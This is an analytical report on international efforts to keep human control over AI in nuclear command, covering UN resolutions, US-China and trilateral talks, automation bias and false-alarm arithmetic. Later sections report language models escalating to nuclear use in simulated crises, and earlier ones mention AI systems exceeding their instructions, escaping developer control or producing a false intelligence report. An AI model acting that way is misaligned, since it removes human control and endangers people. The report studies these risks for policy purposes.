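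No successor to resolution 80/23 or 80/58 is known to have come to a vote in the committee in October or November 2026, or in the full Assembly by early December. This is only weak evidence that no vote took place, because the committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025 and the press reports on only a few each year. In 2026, the news agencies concentrated on Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which the committee passed by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The resolution refers to the failure of the NPT review conference and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to meet their disarmament obligations. The full Assembly was expected to adopt it in early December (UA.News, *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*, 2026).

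The agenda item did not require anyone to submit a new draft on AI. Mexico might have preferred to wait, either because the conference in May had gone badly or because a second vote could have shown a loss of support. If there was a second vote, the most interesting question is whether Russia, India or the United States changed position, because all three had made new statements on human control after the first vote.

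### What a resolution can do without the states it addresses

The Assembly cannot make a nuclear-armed state change its command system, and it cannot inspect that system or find out whether it contains AI. It can instruct UN staff, which is how the Secretary-General's report and the Geneva talks came about. Mexico chose not to seek such instructions on nuclear command. A modest next step would be to ask the Secretary-General to collect each nuclear-armed state's answer to paragraph 2. Some would not reply, but other states would then have a list of those that had.

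A resolution can also supply wording and support for other forums. When the president of the NPT conference included human control in his drafts in May 2026, delegates could point out that 118 states had recently voted to demand it. The passage was narrower than the resolution, and Russia's objection helped to remove it. The conference works by consensus, so the General Assembly majority was not enough to keep the passage in.

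Australia hoped for a more gradual effect, and its delegate called the resolution a "demand signal" that the rest of the world expects human control and openness about nuclear policy. India promised human control of nuclear decisions at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, and Russia and the United States made or renewed such promises in their national reports that spring. These promises roughly match what the Assembly had urged, but Russia and the United States had reason to write those reports for the NPT conference anyway, and none of the three countries is known to have cited the resolution. They also didn't explain how they apply the principle, which the Assembly had requested as well.

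Older resolutions show that such pressure can continue for decades without success. India first proposed its resolution on alert levels in 1998. The committee approved it again in 2025, by 116 votes to 15, and India was still asking for the same changes a year later.

The Assembly could in principle adopt a treaty on human control by majority vote. It adopted the treaty banning nuclear tests this way in 1996, after negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia told the First Committee in 2025 that 187 states had signed that treaty and 178 had ratified it. It is still not in force because some of the states it names as required ratifiers, including the United States, have not ratified it.

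## Talks among the leaders of the United States, China and Russia

No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command. In talks between leaders, by contrast, every participant can order a nuclear strike and has to accept the text. The resulting texts are short, and the one Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024 has a single sentence on human control. Two years later, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen, China, that does not mention AI.

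### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint text, and each side published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. There is no public record of a second round under Biden.

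On 16 November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima during the yearly Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They signed nothing, and each government again published its own account, but this time both accounts included the same sentence. The leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the English wording quoted by War on the Rocks (2026). The White House added that the leaders wanted militaries to develop AI prudently and responsibly.

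The sentence matters because the two governments' accounts of it match, so neither can later claim that the other made it up. Nothing from Geneva had matching accounts, and little of what Trump and Xi discussed in 2026 has them.

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that American officials had worked on the sentence for a couple of years. The United States had made its own promise in 2022 and wanted China to make a similar one. The result was, in his words, "much simpler, less expansive". McGuire still saw it as a rare success, because Chinese officials are seldom willing to commit to anything on nuclear policy.

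No Chinese account of the negotiations is public, so it is hard to say why Beijing agreed in Lima when it had not answered Dean's appeal in May. The narrow wording probably helped, because China gave up no weapons and no use of AI except in the final decision. The Communist Party also insists on controlling the army, so it has its own reasons for keeping that decision away from a machine.

The secrecy found in the P5 process would also make the sentence harder to put into practice because, as Vaddi noted, both countries keep their military uses of AI well hidden.

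### Ideas before the 2026 summits

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 looked like a chance to take the subject further. A group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in late April. *Ahead of Beijing*, the group's paper, concludes that there is a basis for a structured dialogue on AI and cites a Wall Street Journal report that AI would be on the summit's agenda. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, is more doubtful that the two sides could agree on military uses.

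Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the 2024 statement, which would also have helped the NPT review conference then under way in New York. It also suggested that they discuss how to handle AI errors during a crisis, as well as launch decisions. The two militaries could add AI emergencies to their existing procedures for contacting each other, and then practise them. There is no sign that Trump and Xi did any of this in Beijing.

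The most detailed proposals came from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their ideas in September, shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Washington. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarised the proposals.

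Both describe a risk that the Lima sentence does not cover. One country's AI system could break into the other's nuclear command network, perhaps because it malfunctioned, went beyond its instructions or was taken over by a hacker. The country under attack would see only that someone was interfering with its ability to command its weapons, and it might have minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered the attack. This could lead to nuclear war even if both countries kept the decision to launch entirely in human hands.

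Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the term for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

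As Reuters describes them, these rules depend on whether a person or a program starts the attack. A cyberattack on NC3 ordered by a human would break neither rule, though it would frighten the victim at least as much as one started by a program. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the victim can rarely tell which of the two began the attack. A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3 would cover those ordered by humans, but governments that want to keep the option of attacking NC3 this way in a war would be much less likely to accept it.

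Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what happened. Over a hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was an accident, or that it was still investigating.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to something like the hotline later that month, but there is no evidence that they got the idea from Jiang.

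### The September summit and its two accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the summit, mainly to discuss trade. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, outside those consultations.

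Trump then received Xi at the White House, which published a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to the fact sheet, the two countries would create a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the White House said that China had agreed to use it too.

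The Chinese account was more restrained, describing a continuation of existing talks where the Americans had announced a new institution. In the lines that War on the Rocks quotes, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and together prevent its misuse. Those lines do not mention the incident channel, although a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, later listed it among the points both sides had agreed on. Chinese officials also kept using the term "AI", which still appeared in the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) four days after the fact sheet.

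The Chinese account also contains the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks treats this as an echo of the Lima statement, but the resemblance is weak. The Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while this one covers all AI, military or not. A government could satisfy it with a measure unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as an off switch for a chatbot.

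Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Washington and agreed that Iran can never have one, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese statements on AI mention nuclear command.

Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether the channel has anything to do with nuclear weapons. A qualifying incident might be a false alarm in a warning system or a commercial model that escapes its developer's control.

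The choice of negotiators suggests the second. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, is formally responsible for AI, while in Washington several agencies share the subject. Yet a finance minister and a vice premier in charge of trade lead the dialogue. This helps because both governments need the trade talks and keep attending them, whereas in 2024 China declined a follow-up meeting on nuclear weapons. But it also means that a trade dispute could end the AI talks. The trade truce expires in January, and both governments were threatening new measures over computer chips in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

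### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent returned to the subject in a New York speech on 10 November, saying the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was apparently not working yet. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能* (2026) adds that he planned to discuss the subject with Chinese officials in Shenzhen.

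Only UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives a specific date, saying that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin still gave November as the agreed month, which suggests that that meeting did not count as the promised exchange.

By early December there was no public report that officials had met on the 27th and no announcement of a delay. They may have met quietly, but China's commerce ministry had announced the September round within days, so the lack of news makes it somewhat more likely that the November round was delayed.

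Even if it did take place, it may not have covered nuclear weapons. In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri says the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's remarks about testing and has little to do with early-warning radars.

### The three-power meeting in Shenzhen

Expectations for Shenzhen came largely from a South China Morning Post report of 11 November, based on unnamed sources. According to Kommersant's summary, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), China, Russia and the United States were discussing the use of AI in the nuclear field, with the aim of reaching an agreement to control it. They had spent several weeks on the agenda for a possible meeting of their leaders and had already dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear disarmament from it.

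*媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays more of the same report. One source said the three countries were focusing on subjects they could agree on, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed AI in key weapon systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

A sentence about AI from the three leaders was plausible because it would have let them say something on nuclear weapons without mentioning warhead numbers. Trump wanted to talk about nuclear weapons, and Putin's spokesman said that Russia was willing to discuss disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. China has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each.

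Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November for a little over an hour. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration, which has four points. The first three cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, and the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as the P5 leaders did in 2022. They add that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

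The leaders issued the statement against nuclear war that the newspaper's sources had predicted, but nothing on AI. They set no date for the dialogue and did not say who would take part or what it would cover. The term "nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI in nuclear command, along with almost any other issue involving nuclear weapons.

No government has explained why AI is missing. The sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got, or the three governments may have run out of time. If one of them objected, Russia is the most likely to have done so, given its record at the General Assembly and the NPT conference. But Russia wants the nuclear-armed states to lead on this subject, so a meeting of the three largest of them should have suited it.

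The Chinese and Russian governments released the text. The White House had published nothing when Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* appeared. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, therefore attribute the news of the agreement to China and Russia. Trump attended the meeting and nobody in his administration is known to have disowned the declaration, so there is little reason to doubt that he accepted it. But the White House's delay makes it harder to tell how seriously Washington takes the dialogue.

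At the summit, Xi proposed regular high-level meetings, open channels of communication and early consultation on sensitive issues to make the three less likely to misjudge each other, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. None of these proposals is in the declaration. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, had said the summit could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations.

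### What Bessent reported

Trump and Xi also met alone that day, before Putin joined them. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a third version from the same interview, in which both sides agree that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

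The first of these versions covers every military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone picking a target. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". A nuclear strike is surely major, so under all three versions a machine could not start a nuclear war by itself. But "involved" is a weak word, and Bessent did not say that the person must make the final decision, which the Lima sentence requires.

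He also spoke separately about nuclear weapons. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him describing a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth. Nothing in these reports suggests he connected the two subjects.

No document confirms what he said. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account comes closest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention the military. Xinhua also reports this as something Xi said to Trump. It records what the two sides agreed in a separate passage, about an action plan for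 relations in general, and the drafters apparently made this distinction deliberately.

Trump's remarks are even vaguer. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may have meant military AI, commercial AI or both.

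In Lima the two governments put the same words in both accounts, but after Shenzhen only one official, Bessent, described an agreement, and he did so in a television interview. He may well have described the conversation accurately. He was on the trip and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and Xi's published remark is compatible with what he said. But if China deployed an autonomous weapon next year, the United States could not cite anything China had published that rules it out. China could not cite any such American statement either, and the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command only seven weeks before the summit.

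| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What officials or the press only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries with different emphases | – |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The same sentence in both accounts: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | United States: a new dialogue and an incident channel. China: the dialogue can continue, and AI must stay under human control | – |
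| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | China: Xi says AI must always remain under human control | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | A dialogue on nuclear risks; nothing on AI | Earlier talks on AI in nuclear command |

### How the talks compare with Cold War precedents

War on the Rocks argues that the American and Chinese arrangements make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. They don't limit either country's AI or change the balance of power, and neither side can verify or enforce them. This seems right, and judging them as confidence-building measures is fairer than asking whether they amount to a treaty. A treaty on military AI is unlikely soon, because the technology has too many civilian uses for inspectors to spot cheating easily, and neither country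 wants to give up an advantage whose size it cannot yet estimate.

The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. In 1972 the two countries agreed on measures to avoid dangerous incidents at sea. In 1987 they created two centres to reduce nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

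The 2013 extension is the most useful precedent for AI because the two countries used staff and equipment already in place for one danger to handle another. Chatham House similarly suggests adding AI emergencies to existing crisis procedures, which would probably be quicker than building a new channel through the treasury.

China and the United States have less to build on, however. They have a military hotline, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by Reuters, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. In the incidents Jiang describes, the two sides would have minutes, so a new hotline will not help unless someone on the Chinese side has permission to answer it.

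AI is also a harder subject than ships. A captain can see the other vessel, and both navies know afterwards whether it came too close. When software malfunctions, its owner may not know, and the other country cannot check an assurance that it was an accident, which a government that had ordered an attack would also give. Private companies also build and run much of the technology. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks on the United States, but the Chinese government may not have ordered any given attack or even known about it.

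The older measures came after a crisis that had frightened both sides. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war are still lacking, and he fears that only a catastrophe will make governments reconsider. A possible warning came in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when, according to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. The article gives few details, so the danger is hard to judge. The Lima sentence does not cover this kind of error. Such an error would also severely test the incident channel, because an official would have to call a rival and admit that his own side had almost believed a false AI report.

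Measures like these can also fail because states drop them when relations worsen, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Negotiators can come to value the meetings more than the results, which is a danger for the US-China dialogue because it has so far mostly announced further talks. Bessent and He could most usefully settle which incidents the two countries must report and which office must answer at any hour. Neither point would require the countries to reveal anything about their nuclear command systems.

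## What a promise of human control does and does not prevent

Human control is the one commitment that recurs in nearly all of these forums, though its scope varies from text to text. The narrowest version covers only the final decision. If all nine nuclear-armed states made and kept that promise, no machine could start a nuclear war by giving the order. But a president could still start one because software had wrongly detected incoming missiles.

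### What it rules out and what it permits

The narrow promise rules out a system that detects an attack, classifies it as real and fires back without human approval. As far as Su and colleagues know, no state operates an autonomous nuclear weapon yet.

Some weapons would be hard to classify, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. A person would presumably decide to launch it, as with a missile. But a missile lands within about half an hour, while the drone could travel or wait for much longer, and its software might choose when and where to attack. The Lima sentence does not settle whether a single human decision at launch would be enough.

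Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted the possible uses of AI in a nuclear force into eight groups: weapons research, monitoring, advice to decision-makers, planning, communications, maintenance, managing the forces and directing them. The narrow promise restricts only the extreme end of the last group, where software would have the authority to launch. It allows AI to pick out a launch in the satellite data, estimate how many missiles are coming, write the president's summary and rank the options, as long as the president makes the decision. The wider promise of 2022 requires people to take part in those earlier steps, but it does not keep AI out of them.

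### No shared definition

The talks on autonomous conventional weapons have produced the most detailed account of human control so far. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report on what states in those talks consider necessary. Much of the list also appears in Russia's 2026 working paper, including limits on a weapon's targets and how long it operates, and a way to switch it off. But the states also think the operator should be able to use his own judgement and should know enough about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law.

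This list is not much help with nuclear warning. The mission of a radar that has to run all the time cannot be shortened, and software that classifies radar signals does not attack anything. It is also difficult to know "enough" about a system if its designers cannot fully explain how it reached a conclusion.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on a declaration by Nobel laureates, sets out a minimum standard that suits nuclear decisions better. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. An outsider could turn this into fairly precise questions, such as whether the president's briefing marks the parts written by AI. No government is known to have adopted this standard.

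Governments also differ on whether human control is a matter of principle. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", in a translation by Su and colleagues. He added that the weapons are so powerful that they require constant human attention. But "currently" suggests that he was judging today's technology, and that his view could change as it improves. Russia's 2026 promise that technological progress will not change its policy is firmer, but it doesn't define human involvement either.

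### Software that outsiders cannot check

Even with a perfect definition of human control, a promise to maintain it would be hard to verify. A launch system that needs human approval may look the same as one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. A state could show an inspector a console with an approval button, then remove the approval requirement in a software update the following week.

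To be sure that a state was keeping a promise of human control, an inspector would have to read the system's code, confirm that this was the code actually running, and come back after every update. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to allow that, because anyone who knows the code well enough to verify it also knows where to attack it. Saltini and Pan conclude in a 2024 War on the Rocks article that there is no simple way to verify these commitments.

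A government may not know whether it is keeping its promise. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A contractor could add a model to a data feed several steps before the data reaches the early-warning centre, and the officials who wrote the promise might never hear of it.

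Some governments might also want their rivals to doubt the promise. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. A state that fears a first strike could therefore promise human control in New York but hint during a crisis that its response is automated.

### People who defer to the machine

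During its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is enough time for a person to press a button but hardly enough to question a computer's assessment.

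An operator may accept the software's output without question, which is called automation bias. He may then act on a false alert, or miss a real attack because the software raised no alert. Some humans in the loop make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

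### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the operator. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, odd reflections and sensor faults. Each event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real attack. The software raises an alert for 99% of real attacks and 0.1% of harmless events.

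For any one event, the chance of a true alert is 0.00001 × 0.99, or about 0.00001. The chance of a false alert is 0.99999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, which is a hundred times higher. So only about 1% of the system's alerts are correct. The system is accurate, but attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more alerts than attacks do.

Over a year, the 1,000 events produce about one false alert. An operator who catches 99% of false alerts would pass on about one a century, while an operator who catches half would pass on about one every two years. Both satisfy the pledge, because a person checked the alert. Senior officers and the president would still have to act before a false alert that got past the operator could lead to a launch, but they would be dealing with a warning that a human had apparently confirmed.

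Now suppose engineers improve the software so that it raises a false alert for only 0.01% of harmless events. The table shows both versions of the software with both operators, assuming the operators never dismiss a real attack.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | Share the operator catches | False alerts passed on a year | Chance that an alert passed on is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 50% |
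| 0.1% | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 99% | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 17% |

The better software is safer if the operator stays equally careful. But an operator who comes to trust it and catches only half of its false alerts passes on 0.05 a year, five times as many as a careful operator with the worse software. A military could therefore buy better software, keep its promise of human control and still end up with a more dangerous system.

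A second sensor would help more than a better operator. If two independent systems, each with the original error rates, both had to raise an alert, there would be about one false alert in a thousand years, and an alert would be right about 91% of the time. The United States checks infrared satellites against radar for this reason. The method works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. No national pledge mentions that using the same AI model to interpret both sets of data would remove much of the protection, because a flaw in the model could produce both alerts.

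### How people respond to a machine's advice

This calculation depends most on the share of false alerts that operators catch, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have published that figure. Some of the closest recent evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

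Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers also told each person whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while the public switched at about the same rate either way. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude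 that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They think military education and experience with AI may be the reason, though they cannot prove it.

This is mildly encouraging for the pledge, since it suggests that training can make the human in the loop more useful. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to take anyone's advice, whatever they think of AI.

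Officers in a warning centre cannot become good at recognising nuclear attacks in the same way, because they never see one. They also work with a machine that is accurate nearly all the time. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators are therefore most likely to miss a rare mistake when the system has worked reliably for years.

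### What language models choose in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied the advice itself. In the best-known recent study, Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games in which large language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action from a list of 30, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

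Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons on the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, a random "accident" built into the simulation had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level, and in the third, Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

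The rules account for part of this. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side won once it had gained enough. The models also played assigned roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk. The 95% figure may also overstate nuclear use. Payne seems to count every game in which an action passed a certain point on the scale. Threatening a strategic strike is above that point, so a game with only a threat would count.

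The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in games without a deadline, but did so in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not fully explain the difference, but a president who wants to launch before enemy warheads land would also face one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reported much less dramatic results. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on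 the model. Nearly all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often, a version of Gemini, did so in 1.9% of its answers.

The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about half of the games would include it. The rules, the roles and each side's reactions to the other could explain much of the remaining difference.

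Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for decision support is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed. A leader who asked such a model once would get an answer with a short justification and would not know that asking again might produce a different one. Some models' answers also depended on whether the question included a threat to the state's survival and a nuclear strike as a possible response.

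Neither study tests the promise of human control, because no human took part in the decisions. The simulations cannot show how often a president would follow a model's advice, or how a model would behave in a real crisis. They are even weaker evidence about the software in actual warning systems, which may not be a language model. Payne writes that no one proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. To measure the danger that the pledge does not prevent, researchers would have to run a realistic exercise in which experienced officers, under time pressure, receive a model's advice, some of it deliberately wrong.

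### Why the pledge may still be worth having

A government that makes this promise gives up no weapons, admits no inspectors and can keep using AI for nearly everything it wants. Seven states that agree on little else have been able to support the pledge in some form because it requires so little of them, which is also the usual complaint about it.

A promise of human control also guards against an unlikely but real danger, since a frightened government could be tempted by a modern version of the Soviet Perimetr system. It is easier to rule out such a system before anyone has built it and come to depend on it. A public promise also gives officers and engineers something to cite if a superior asks them to automate a launch. Su and colleagues think the P5 have broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm, and want all the nuclear-armed states to confirm it explicitly.

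Later talks can also build on the promise, as the General Assembly did when it asked governments to explain how they carry it out. Asking a government what its promise means is much easier than asking it to discuss its command system when it has made no promise.

The best argument against the pledge is that governments may make it and then do nothing more. Su and colleagues quote a warning by Saltini and Pan that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to back them up. This is a reason to strengthen the pledge rather than drop it, because putting no limit on AI's role would be worse. There are four main proposals for strengthening it.

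### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

In War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Each state would have to show that its whole system, including AI, other software and people, stays below that limit. Such a limit would distinguish between the two operators in the calculation above, which the present pledge cannot do.

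The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators used to require particular safety features without asking how likely each kind of accident was. In 1975 a study of reactor safety began to change this by mapping the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimating the probability of each. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large release of radioactive material. Operators have some freedom in how they meet such a goal. The commission compares this to a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device does it automatically.

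A ceiling of this kind would keep working as the technology changed, but it would be very hard to meet. The careful operator in the example passes on 0.01 false alerts a year. If states adopted the reactor figure of one in a million a year, the rest of the chain could let no more than one in 10,000 of those alerts lead to a launch. With the careless operator, the limit would be one in 500,000.

The main objection is that nobody could calculate the real number with confidence. Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but there are no comparable data on how presidents respond to false warnings. Past failure rates are also a poor guide when a hacker may be trying to cause the failure. Other states could not check the result, and a government might adjust its assumptions until the system passed. A government would also find it awkward to announce an acceptable chance of accidental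 nuclear war, though it accepts some chance even if it sets no number. The method would probably be most useful inside a government, as part of a fail-safe review, because mapping the chain of failures can reveal the weakest step even if the final figure is unreliable.

### Limits by function

A second approach is to decide which jobs AI may do. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as maintenance, and setting explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions. It also wants a special testing regime for nuclear systems to measure how well people and AI perform together. Such tests could show what share of false alerts operators catch, which is the number missing from the calculation.

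Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an achievable first goal. Members of the US Congress introduced a national version in 2023 that would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. For other uses of AI, regulators could copy the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher.

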